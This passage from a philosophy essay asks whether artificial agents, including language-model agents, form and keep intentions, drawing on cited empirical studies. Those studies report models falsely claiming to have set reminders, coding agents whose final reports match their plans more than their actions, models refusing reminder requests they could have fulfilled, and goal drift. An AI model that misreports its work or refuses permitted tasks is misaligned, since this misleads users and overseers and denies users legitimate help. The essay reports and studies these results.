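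Accurate self-prediction can also become impossible when a forecast affects an agent's choices. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) formulates the claim that we can't always predict a free agent's act, even if we know everything about the agent and its situation and it doesn't choose at random. If a program reads each forecast of its next move and then does the opposite, no forecast it reads can be correct. The chooser avoids this problem because it reports what it has already settled on.

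The chooser therefore has something like practical knowledge, provided that two further conditions hold. One is that its entry leads reliably to the act. If someone had disconnected the motors, "I am going east" would be false. A 99% success rate is probably good enough, especially if the engineer can explain it by how the robot steers, which would be the machine's counterpart to know-how.

The program also has to use the entry as information. A bare motor command would steer the robot just as well but would hardly be a belief. The chooser sends its destination to the control system, and it might also infer that it will be upstairs in ten minutes and plan its next job accordingly. Van Zee and colleagues' household robot similarly plans its cooking on the assumption that it will buy food. Neither robot needs a detailed model of its own habits.

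### Which designs the requirement excludes

The weak form excludes very few artificial agents. A thermostat satisfies it trivially, because it has no beliefs about what it will do and so never believes that it won't turn on the heating. A program fails only if it keeps a plan that it predicts it won't carry out. Shoham's consistency conditions prevent some of these cases but not all, since an agent might be able to carry out a plan and still predict that it won't.

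Requiring practical knowledge excludes more programs. The table program moves the robot without representing where it is going. The recalculator briefly represents its next step, but has at most a forecast of whether it will deliver the parcel. The planner can meet the requirement if it treats its stored plan as information about what it will do. Many programs that calculate expected utility could also meet it, because the calculation doesn't prevent an agent from recording its choice and relying on the record.

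The objection that programs can't have practical knowledge because they don't take responsibility for what they do depends on what taking responsibility means. If it means being a proper target of blame, programs would be excluded in principle, but this requirement seems too strong. Small children know that they are building a tower, without watching their hands to find out, before we can reasonably blame them for much. If taking responsibility means only treating a failure in one's action as one's own mistake and correcting it, the chooser already does something like it when it drifts west and steers back.

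## Whether language-model agents form and keep intentions

An engineer designed the chooser to store its decisions, but a language model has no component designed for that. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To turn the model into an agent, engineers put it in a longer loop, where some of the text it produces counts as a request to use a tool, for example to run a test or create a reminder. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model writes a message that contains no request. The agent may also write a plan, either in the text or in a separate task list, and some agents keep notes that outlast the conversation. Training fixes the numbers inside the network,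 called weights, before any of this starts, so any difference between Monday's agent and Tuesday's is in the text, the notes or the tools.

A language-model agent is decision-theoretic only in a loose sense. It assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to states of the world, such as rain or a blocked corridor, and nobody has given it explicit utilities. Its choices may still fit some utility function, but that alone means little, because without restrictions on the function, a stone's behavior fits one too. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites more specific evidence from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. An early ChatGPT model made higher offers as proposer after it had played the responder, although GPT-4's offers stayed the same. This suggests that a model can take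 the other player's position into account. But neither this result nor Ward and colleagues' tests of GPT-4's aims is evidence that a model decides anything in advance.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The clearest evidence of a state that precedes and steers an output comes from rhyming verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that go with a recognisable concept. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a feature for words rhyming with "it" was active at the start of the second line. Anthropic, which makes the model, had guessed that it composed such lines word by word, without much forethought.

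According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers then suppressed the rhyme feature, and in "habit" when they kept that feature but suppressed "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a test of where the plan is. Suppressing the planned word and injecting another changed the ending only when done at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme.

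This is like changing "east" to "west" in the planner's stored plan and watching the robot go west. The state at the line break can influence the rhyme because the network can use what it computed at earlier tokens when it computes later ones. The state therefore has the role of control, at least over a single line.

An intention should also lead the agent to find means to its end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether changing the rhyme features also changes the words leading up to the rhyme. It measured how long the new line stayed the same as the original, and compared this with how long two lines stay the same when they differ only through random sampling. The intervention changed the words before the rhyme more than sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a simpler case in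 all 23 models it studied. Steering a model towards an answer that begins with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer.

Some models seem to rhyme without forming a plan at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity there in three families of models, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But replacing that activity affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others continued to rely on the last word of the first line, which was still available to them when they produced the rhyme. In those models the information at the line break, like the forecaster's report about the robot, could be correct without influencing the outcome.

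*Planning or Improvisation?* repeated the intervention on other open models and never redirected a rhyme. When it steered a model throughout the line, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. The failure may reflect the models themselves, or the tools for finding features in them may have missed the relevant ones. Since planning appears to increase with size, negative results from small models are a poor guide to the largest current ones.

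Even the positive results cover only a few words, and they leave open whether the model has settled on "rabbit" or merely favours it. If it has settled on "rabbit", it should keep that rhyme when a slightly better one becomes available, just as the planner kept its route when a slightly quicker one opened. Testing this would mean making another rhyme a little more attractive halfway through the line and seeing whether the model switched, rather than erasing or replacing the planned word.

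### Promises with nothing behind them

An intention to do something tomorrow has to outlast the conversation. A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" can seem to have such an intention. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that fluent language can make a system seem to have more of a mind than the evidence supports. They call this *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in random patterns. With a promise, however, we can check whether anything that would lead the chatbot to keep it remains after the conversation ends.

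In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out. They gave 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run. The models failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2%, and in another 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder.

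The exact figure is uncertain because the language model that classified the responses counted some as failures that human annotators did not. Allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the rate at no less than 31.5%. The rate also depends on where the requests came from. When responses from a customer-support version of the assistant are also counted, the models failed on 51.7% of requests the researchers had written from templates and 26.2% of those from a collection of voice commands.

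Because an agent could never have kept an empty promise, making one is not a failure to hold an intention or carry one out. The agent may still have intended to keep it, just as someone can sincerely intend to catch a train that, unknown to her, isn't running. The models may have lacked information about themselves. When Tang and colleagues added a plain statement that the model runs only when the user writes and cannot contact anyone, the failure rate fell to 25.0%. The remaining failures are harder to attribute to missing information. If a model took in the statement and still promised a reminder, then even the weak form of the belief requirement implies that it didn't intend to give one. If it didn't take in the statement, it may have met the weak form only because it had no relevant belief about what it would do.

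Promises that the agent could keep are a better test. In another setup, the models had tools for scheduling tasks and creating reminders. To keep a promise to act later, they had to use one of these tools before their turn ended, because otherwise they wouldn't run at the promised time. They made 16.4% of the relevant promises without using a tool. More than half of these were in replies that asked for a missing detail, such as what time the user wanted. Without those replies, the figure was 7.6%.

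On Bratman's theory, these promises are a clear case of means-end incoherence. The traveller can wait until Sunday to choose between the cab and the bus, but the agent must arrange the reminder before the end of the turn in which it promises one. The promise remains in the conversation, but nothing will make the model read it at nine. Such an agent seems never to have formed a lasting intention, rather than to have formed one and forgotten it.

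When the models had a scheduler, telling them about their runtime did not reduce failures. Telling them more strongly to schedule every later action or not promise it did not reduce the share of unscheduled promises either, but it did make them refuse more requests for reminders that they could have set.

These problems are much smaller in at least one newer model. Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses and usually told the user that it couldn't do what they wanted. With a scheduler, it left only 1.2% of its promises without a tool call, partly because it often asked a question before acting. The comparison is rough because GPT-6.1 Sol also classified all the responses, including its own, and ran with different settings from the other models. Even so, the high failure rates are probably more characteristic of small models than of language-model agents in general.

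### Remembering a task and doing it on time

An agent that has recorded an intention can lose it, or can keep it and still not act when the time comes. Psychologists study both kinds of failure under the name *prospective memory*. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts one of their tests for language-model agents. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it must choose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and can also carry out tasks it heard about earlier, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Some tasks have a cue in the story, but for others the agent must check a clock, an inbox or another source it cannot see by default.

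The score penalises both missed tasks and needless actions:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of tasks the agent does on time, FP is the number of actions it takes that weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it misses. An agent that did 60 of the 81 tasks on time, missed the other 21 and took 20 actions that weren't due would score 120 / (120 + 20 + 21), or about 75%.

Eight models averaged 60.0% with no special help. The best setup, which let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check its sources, averaged 65.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, although the paper's abstract mistakenly reports the average as its score. Since the larger models generally did better than the smaller ones, the averages may understate how well newer models perform.

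A written list of pending tasks raised the average only to 62.8%, though it should have helped a great deal if the agents had mainly lost track of their tasks. The agents did worst on tasks whose cue was in a source other than the clock. Even with automatic reminders every 30 minutes, a single agent did only 15.8% of these on time. This looks more like a failure to notice the right moment than a failure to hold the intention. For tasks carried over from an earlier day, no setup did more than half on time, and either kind of failure could explain that.

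*TriggerBench* (2026) more directly separates remembering an instruction from acting on it. With 100,000 tokens of text to search, models could retrieve nearly everything when asked, but were much worse at acting on it unprompted. This doesn't show that they kept their intentions and only failed to carry them out. An agent can repeat an instruction without still intending to follow it, just as a man can remember deciding to learn the piano years after giving up the idea.

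People can also have an intention and fail to act on it. The woman who forgets to post her bills still intended to post them, and part of the reason for thinking so is that a reminder would have led her to post them. We could test an agent the same way, by prompting it at the right moment and checking whether it does the right task. Liu and Gabriel's automatic reminders are close to such a test. With a reminder every 30 minutes, the agents did more of the tasks that required checking a source, but needless actions across the eight models rose from 199 to 489. The reminders seem partly to have made the agents do more of everything, which we wouldn't expect if each reminder simply revived a particular intention.

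### Plans that agents drop

Coding agents often write down what they are going to do, so their plans can serve as a record to compare with their actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for 2,646 sessions with real developers. They sorted planned steps and actions into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands, and defined the divergence between a plan P and a log of actions L as

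1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

Here |P| is the number of planned steps, and LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both P and L. If an agent plans to read, write and run, but instead reads, runs and then writes, the longest such sequence has two steps and the divergence is 1/3. The average divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps altogether.

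These figures are approximate. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would count as having done what it planned. On the other hand, a language model extracted the plans from the agents' text, and when the researchers checked a sample, about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the text.

Dropping a step can also be reasonable. An agent may read the code and discover that a planned change is unnecessary, just as Bratman's traveller would drop his plan to take the bus if a friend offered him a lift. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no connection between dropped steps and how much developers had to correct afterwards, though we might expect one if agents usually dropped steps carelessly. But they did not measure why agents dropped steps, so their results don't show how often an agent reconsidered its plan and how often it lost track of it.

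We can't settle this from the agents' reports. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that this doesn't show intent and that they can't say what causes it. But it is evidence against treating the reports as practical knowledge. The chooser also reported its route from a stored plan, but it steered back when it drifted, so its route matched its report again.

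Researchers have tested larger goals by putting agents under pressure to abandon them. In 2025, Arike and colleagues found that agents could drift from their goals over long stretches of text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent agents in a stock-trading simulation, where the goal was to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. These agents mostly kept to the goal under pressure, so the 2025 findings may no longer hold for newer agents that start afresh. But when the newer agents started with text from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the goal.

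*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levelled off, and that reminding the model of its goal reduced the drift. Part of the problem was apparently that the models didn't hold on to the goal, since a reminder would have made no difference if they had been unable to carry it out.

### Where the intention would be

The agents that inherited another agent's drift did so through text, so at least part of what determines whether an agent keeps its aim is outside the network.

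When a language model plans a rhyme, the plan exists inside the network as a temporary state of its activity. The network is unlikely to hold an intention about tomorrow, though, because its weights are the same in every conversation and so can't contain the intention to remind one particular user about her rent. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session could count as a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This would explain how the same model can aim to win at chess in one conversation and to write poetry in another, but a session's aims would still need to be recorded somewhere to affect a later session.

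A written plan lasts longer, and an engineer can edit it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. But a written plan is not an intention on its own. If a woman writes a dentist's appointment in her diary and then forgets about it, it is doubtful that she still intends to go.

The best candidate is probably the whole loop of model, scheduler and stored entry. Suppose an agent schedules a reminder to send a message at nine the next morning. The model computes nothing overnight. At nine the scheduler runs it, and it reads the entry and sends the message. The act depends on both the entry and the model's appropriate response to it, and together they control the act as the planner's stored plan does. The forgotten diary is different because nothing makes the woman open it in time. If she read it every morning and always acted on what she found, it would be less strange to say that she had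 intended to go all along.

If this is right, an engineer could replace the model without ending the intention, as long as the new model sent the reminder. Removing the scheduler would end the intention, even though the network would be unchanged. The sentence "I'll remind you at nine" could then express an intention in one installation of a model and not in another. People who find this too odd to accept can follow Freire and colleagues and call the loop an "agentic tool", which pursues goals with some autonomy but need not have anything like human intentions.

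### Whether there is anything the agent means

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a language model has beliefs, desires and intentions into two parts. One is whether it has internal states that represent the world, and they conclude that it does. They consider five conditions philosophers have proposed for such states: they should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could then read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal activity changes its output.

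They are undecided on the other part, whether the model has robust dispositions to act. Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by different means. They reply that a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation, but they don't think the existing evidence is decisive. The newer studies help only a little. Keeping a trading goal under pressure is the kind of stability they were looking for, but taking on another agent's drift is another example of the instability that worried them.

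Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are more sceptical. They argue as follows:

1. What a language model writes has a literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.
3. So what they write is meaningless.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment depends on what she intended. They extend the point to all language, because any set of sounds or marks has infinitely many possible interpretations and a speaker has to select one. The intention need not be conscious. Sita *implicitly* intends to say that there is an animal in the window if her thought that there is one explains why she says those words.

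To support the second premise, they point out that a language model breaks text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning. It encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in both senses. It learns only to predict tokens, and which token it produces depends partly on chance. They argue that if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict a missing token.

Mandelkern and Linzen would dispute the first premise. Someone who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except one false claim from a website can still refer to him, because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. Language models got their words from such a community too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about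 the emperor when he calls the aardvark by that name.

A better reply is that the second premise oversimplifies how the network works. "Bat" starts with the same vector in both senses, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates the vector using the surrounding words, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. An implicit intention, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, requires only an internal representation that explains the output in the right way. The state that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "rabbit" seems to qualify, if it represents rabbits.

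Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a language-model agent's words mean anything to it. If the people who wrote the training text had used the same sentences with wildly different meanings, the model would have ended up with the same weights, so nothing inside it seems to depend on what the words mean. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine what her words refer to. Two people could then be alike inside and refer to different things, and it is unclear why two identical networks could not do the same. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a stored entry such as "remind the user about the rent" means nothing to the agent that wrote it, although it will still make the agent send the reminder.

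## Whether playing the role of an intention is enough to have one

The parcel robot's planner has a stored entry, "east", that works much like an intention. Someone who thinks that the planner therefore intends to go east can argue as follows:

1. To intend something is to be in a state with a certain functional role.
2. Some artificial agents have a state with that role.
3. So some artificial agents intend things.

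The first premise applies functionalism to intention. If functionalism is true, it doesn't matter what a state is made of, so neurons and memory chips could both hold intentions. *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (Anderson, 2012) quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who calls states such as belief "functional states specified by their job descriptions" but doubted that conscious feelings could be explained this way. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) finds the same idea in researchers' statements about a language model's confidence. Taken literally, these statements mean that the model has the same kind of state as a confident person, but in a digital medium, and that this state plays the same part in explaining what the model does.

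If the first premise is true, calling a state "only a functional analogue" of an intention can mean only that the state doesn't play the whole role. Functionalists think intentions are like mousetraps. Any device that does everything a mousetrap does is a mousetrap, whoever made it and whatever it is made of. Their opponents think something besides the role matters, as it does with coins. A forged coin may work in every vending machine and still not be a real coin, because the mint didn't make it.

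The second premise depends on how much we include in the role. Ned Block pointed out in 1978 that functionalists can include too much or too little. If the role includes everything that intentions do in adult humans, such as making them embarrassed when they back out, then no program has intentions, but dogs and two-year-olds don't either. If the role is only to store a setting that steers behaviour, then a washing machine set to "cottons" has an intention. Bratman's four roles (control, resistance to reconsideration, prompting a search for means, and excluding incompatible options) avoid both extremes, and the planner's entry plays all four.

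But an intention only prompts someone to look for means in combination with her beliefs, so the planner also needs states that play the role of beliefs, and its map of the building is a reasonable candidate. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines theories that define belief and desire by behavioural dispositions or by how we can interpret a system. It concludes that all the viable theories imply that agents built on language models have beliefs and desires, and that many imply the same about simpler systems. The second premise is therefore plausible for some programs, and most of the dispute is about the first.

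### Symbols that mean something only to their users

In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People pass him Chinese characters, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The symbols do mean something to the computer's users. Searle calls this *derived* intentionality, which printed words also have, whereas a person's thoughts are about things in their own right.

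On this view, the planner's entry is about the east corridor only because an engineer reads it that way. A functionalist can reply that the entry is connected to the corridor whether or not anyone reads it. The robot stores the entry after measuring that corridor, removes it if the corridor is blocked, and drives down the corridor because of it. If the engineer gave the entry an unrelated name throughout the program, the robot would still go to the same place.

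Searle answers that sensors would only give the man in the room more symbols. Functionalists accept this, but they think the whole system understands, and the man is just one part of it. Searle then supposes that the man memorises the rulebook and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. To resist this, a functionalist has to say that there is understanding in the man that he knows nothing about, which many people find hard to believe. The example is less convincing against the robot, because the man's symbols never guide him to anything they stand for. The planner's entry has some kind of meaning independent of its users, but it remains disputed whether this is the kind that thoughts have.

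If Searle is right, the planner has no beliefs about corridors either. His objection applies to machine minds in general, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in the opposite direction, from the premise that language models lack the right intentions to the conclusion that their words are meaningless. A critic can't use each of these claims to support the other, so at least one needs separate evidence.

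Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. According to Anderson, he thinks that human thoughts have only derived intentionality, just like the states of a thermostat. People and machines would then have the same kind of intentionality, but we would have to give up a distinction that seems obvious when we compare a person with a page of print.

### Aims that belong to the designer

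Even if the planner's entry is about the corridor, the planner's aim might still be the engineer's. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) illustrates this objection with a wind-up toy car that came with notched plastic disks, each of which made it follow a different route. The car clearly didn't intend to go anywhere, and if every program is a more complicated disk, no robot intends to go anywhere either.

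Berkich, who defends machine intentions, replies that programmers don't supply everything in a modern machine. A robot with sensors gathers information that nobody coded, and a learning program changes its behaviour by trial and error. Other programs evolve through mutation and selection, and sometimes nobody knows how the result works. His best example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control set a rover's destination, but the rover mapped the ground, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and chose one itself.

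This is a good answer for the route but not for the destination. For the destination, a better comparison is a courier whose employer tells him to take a parcel to the third floor. He intends to take it there, although the aim came from someone else. People don't choose their most basic wants, which weakens the objection that the courier could have refused because he has wants of his own, whereas the rover has only what its makers gave it. A baby reaching for a toy, for example, can't have examined the wants that its genes and upbringing gave it, and we don't attribute its aim to its parents.

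List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, discusses Sven Nyholm's related suggestion that robots act only as junior partners of the people who start and supervise them. List answers that a system that waits for instructions can still make choices once it is active. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

Unlike Searle's objection, this one is about aims. It applies to desires as well as intentions, but not to beliefs, because nobody would claim that a rover's information about the rock in front of it really belongs to mission control.

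### Thinking "I shall"

Lynne Rudder Baker developed an objection to machine intentions in particular in 1981. As Berkich presents it, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something that can form intentions can act.
2. To intend to do A is to think "I shall do A" and endorse the thought, so it requires thinking of oneself in the first person.
3. Computers work only with third-person information, and no amount of that adds up to a first-person thought.
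4. So computers can't act.

Oedipus illustrates the difference between first-person and third-person thought. He demands that the killer of Laius be found without realising that he is the killer, so he is thinking about himself, but not *as* himself. Baker inferred that computers can't lie, make promises or be malevolent, since all of these involve intentions.

Berkich rejects the second premise, arguing that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds he needed. He prefers an account he takes from Davidson, on which someone does A with the intention of doing B if she favours doing B, believes that she will do B by doing A, and does A because of these attitudes, in the right way. Her belief has to be about her, but she needn't think of herself as "I". Baker later allowed something similar when she wrote that a dog that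 wants a bone and digs where she buried it reasons from her own point of view without having any concept of herself.

The caveman is weak evidence, because he might think "I shall climb" very quickly or without noticing. Davidson's account is also a risky basis for defending machine intentions, since it explains only the aim with which someone acts, and Davidson himself gave it up because of pure intending. Berkich's argument may therefore establish that a rover can have an aim, but not that it can be committed to a future act. Berkich himself calls what the rovers do intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and says it would take further argument to show that programs can have attitudes like belief.

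A functionalist could instead question Baker's third premise, using her own example. When Oedipus learns that he is the killer, he stops hunting for the man and blinds himself. First-person thought affects what he does, so it can be part of a functional role. Suppose the building's control system reports that robot 7 is leaking oil, and the parcel robot starts searching the corridors for robot 7. When the parcel robot registers that it *is* robot 7, it stops searching and goes for repair. Baker could reply that the robot isn't conscious of its thoughts as its own. But if intending required that, dogs and babies would probably have no intentions. Baker distinguished their simpler point of view from an adult's to avoid this result.

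### A robot that digs up the wrong thing

Anderson tries to show that no description of a machine's role can determine what it intends. In his story, John builds a robot called Robby to mine a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, John finds that Robby's C1 detector happens to respond to C2, a valuable solvent on another planet, and sends Robby there instead. Robby's central system still produces sentences such as "I want to extract C1", so John installs a cheap translation device in front of Robby's voice-box that changes this to "I want to extract C2". A second device, behind the microphones, changes "C2" in incoming speech to "C1" before it reaches the central system.

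If the devices are part of Robby, then Robby talks about C2, digs up C2 and responds sensibly to questions about C2, so presumably it intends to mine C2. If the devices are attachments, John is deceiving a robot that intends to mine C1. Anderson calls the question of which parts belong to the robot the *composition problem* and argues that functional roles don't settle it.

He then tells the same story about a neighbour, Sally. Someone kidnaps her, takes her to an alien planet and puts two such devices in her brain. She mines C2 while believing she is at home growing flowers. It would be outrageous to say that she now wants to mine C2. Anderson thinks her conscious states determine what she intends and also make it possible to wrong her. He assumes that Robby isn't conscious, so nothing determines what Robby intends.

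Functionalists can appeal to history, since Robby's C1 state developed over years of dealing with C1, just as Sally's thoughts about flowers came from flowers. Anderson objects that, on such theories, words and thoughts gradually come to be about whatever is in the new surroundings. "Madagascar", for example, once referred to part of the African mainland. Sally would then eventually want to mine C2 after all, and it would be arbitrary to pick a day when her thoughts changed. But there can be clear cases without a precise date, and on its first day with the solvent, Robby would clearly still be pursuing C1.

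Consciousness doesn't seem to fully explain Sally's intentions either. A woman born on the alien planet could have the same devices and exactly the same experiences as Sally without ever having come across a flower, and it is doubtful that she would intend to grow any. If she wouldn't, then Sally's past helps determine what Sally intends, and Robby has a past too. Anderson's problem about where an agent ends is harder to answer, but it applies to everything the agent thinks, not just its intentions.

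One can also hold that intentions require consciousness without relying on Robby. On one version, to believe something is to be conscious of it, actually or possibly. Someone who extends this to intention needs the word "possibly", because the woman who means to catch the nine o'clock train still intends to while asleep. An unconscious state preserves her plan during the night. A functionalist will say that this state is an intention because of what it does, and an opponent will say that it is one because it can become conscious. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between them. List keeps consciousness out of his definition of agency because he prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions. That is sensible, but it doesn't refute the view that intending requires consciousness.

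Another proposal is that an agent has an intention only if something is at stake for it. This can't be true of every intention, since people form intentions about things they hardly care about, such as which of two identical tins to buy. It is more plausible that an agent to which nothing mattered could have no intentions. If mattering requires feeling, this is the consciousness requirement again, and it applies to desire before intention. If mattering requires only a tendency to protect certain things, a robot that keeps its battery from running down meets the requirement.

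### The intentional stance and a machine that looks up its answers

Dennett's theory sets a lower bar for having intentions than functionalism does. He says we can predict what something will do by using physics, by assuming that it works as designed, or by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that it will do what is rational given its beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer usually can't use the first two methods, but she can often predict its move by asking what a good player would do. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. Roughly, having an intention just means behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing that intention.

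*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) states this kind of view, *interpretationism*, more carefully. A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must be considerably simpler than the alternatives and make accurate predictions across a wide range of possible circumstances. In the paper's example, a language model uses the invented name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Supposing that the model intends the two names to be equivalent explains its text more easily than describing how the network works.

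Without the requirement of a wide range of circumstances, the planner and the recalculator would count as having the same intentions, since they behave alike on an ordinary day. But under interpretationism, unlike functionalism, it doesn't matter what produces the behaviour.

Block attacked this feature in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. If a user could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns, the machine would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks. Nobody could build it, but Block's argument requires only that we can conceive of it. The machine would talk as intelligently as a person, yet Block thinks all the intelligence would belong to its programmers. If it wrote "I'm going to argue for the other side now"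 and then did, we could predict its remarks by supposing that it intended to, even though it was only looking up stored replies.

A defender of Dennett can reply that the intentional stance is for predicting things that exist, and that our intuitions about a machine bigger than the universe are unreliable. This is a fair defence of the stance as a method, but a definition of what it is to intend something should also give the right answer about merely possible machines. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, from a *supplemented* version that also requires certain background conditions. An interpretationist who agrees with Block could add a condition about how the behaviour is produced.

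Functionalists can agree with Block. Changing the planner's entry changes where the robot goes, what means it looks for and which jobs it turns down, whereas changing one line in Block's machine changes one reply in one conversation. The machine's record of how far the conversation has gone controls what it prints next, but no part of that record plays the role of an intention separately from the machine's other apparent thoughts. So Block's example is evidence against Kim's claim that creatures whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours must have states like ours, but not against the first premise of the argument for machine intentions.

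### When we can't explain behaviour without intentions

List uses Dennett's idea in a way that doesn't make agency depend on the observer. On his definition, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions. He tests whether an AI system meets these conditions by asking whether we have to assume that it does to explain its behaviour. Physicists believe in gravity because their explanations of how things move require it. If our best explanations of an AI system require goals and choices, we have the same kind of reason to believe that it has them. For List, a good explanation of this kind is evidence that a system is an agent, but it isn't what makes the system one.

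The explanation must also be better than its rivals. List excludes thermostats because we can explain them as simple mechanisms. He also excludes chess computers, since we could describe one by a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choice. This argument seems weak, because there are far too many positions to write out, and in practice the rule would be "make the move that scores highest on the program's evaluation". In a footnote, List concedes that someone might say such a rule still describes a choice, so his test may not exclude chess computers.

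List's test also depends on what we can do in practice, and a better-equipped engineer may be able to explain a system that we can't. List can say that the engineer no longer needs this evidence of agency, but that the system is still an agent if it was one before. He then needs an independent account of what an agent is, and his is close to functionalism. On this account, beliefs represent how things are, desires represent a state to be achieved, and the agent acts on them.

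To apply the argument to intentions, we have to ask whether beliefs and desires alone explain everything an agent does. They do for the recalculator, because its map and its preference for short trips account for every step. The planner has the same map and preference, so to explain why it ignores a slightly quicker route, we also have to mention its plan.

List's account of control supports the same conclusion. On his account, a mental state causes an action in the relevant sense if

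- the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and
- the agent would also have performed the action if it had been in that state in other, similar circumstances.

If the robot would have gone west had its planner not stored "east", the entry meets the first condition. It meets the second if the robot also goes east when the floor is wet or the parcel is heavier. The exact electrical state of the memory chips doesn't meet the first condition, because the robot would still have gone east if the same entry had been stored in another part of the memory. The stored entry therefore explains the robot's choice better than the electrical state does.

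But saying that the robot has a stored plan explains all this just as well as saying that it has an intention. Someone who believes that intending requires consciousness can accept that the plan is real, that it causes the robot's behaviour and that we need it to explain that behaviour. The indispensability argument is therefore good support for the second premise, that some artificial agents have a state with the right role. It supports the first only if calling the plan an intention explains something more.

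### Quasi-intentions

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers introduces terms for discussing language models without first settling such disputes. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he stipulates that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. He defines *quasi-desire* similarly. Interpretationists would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject interpretationism, so he offers only a definition of a new term.

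We can extend his terms and say that a system has a *quasi-intention* to do A if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that intends to do A. If we follow Bratman in interpreting it, the system must act as if it were sticking to A and looking for means to it, not merely as if it wanted A.

Having quasi-intentions doesn't show that a program lacks real ones. The definition of a quasi-intention concerns only how we can interpret behaviour, so the woman packing for her train has a quasi-intention to catch it as well as an intention. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk, Chalmers describes the language models we interact with as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

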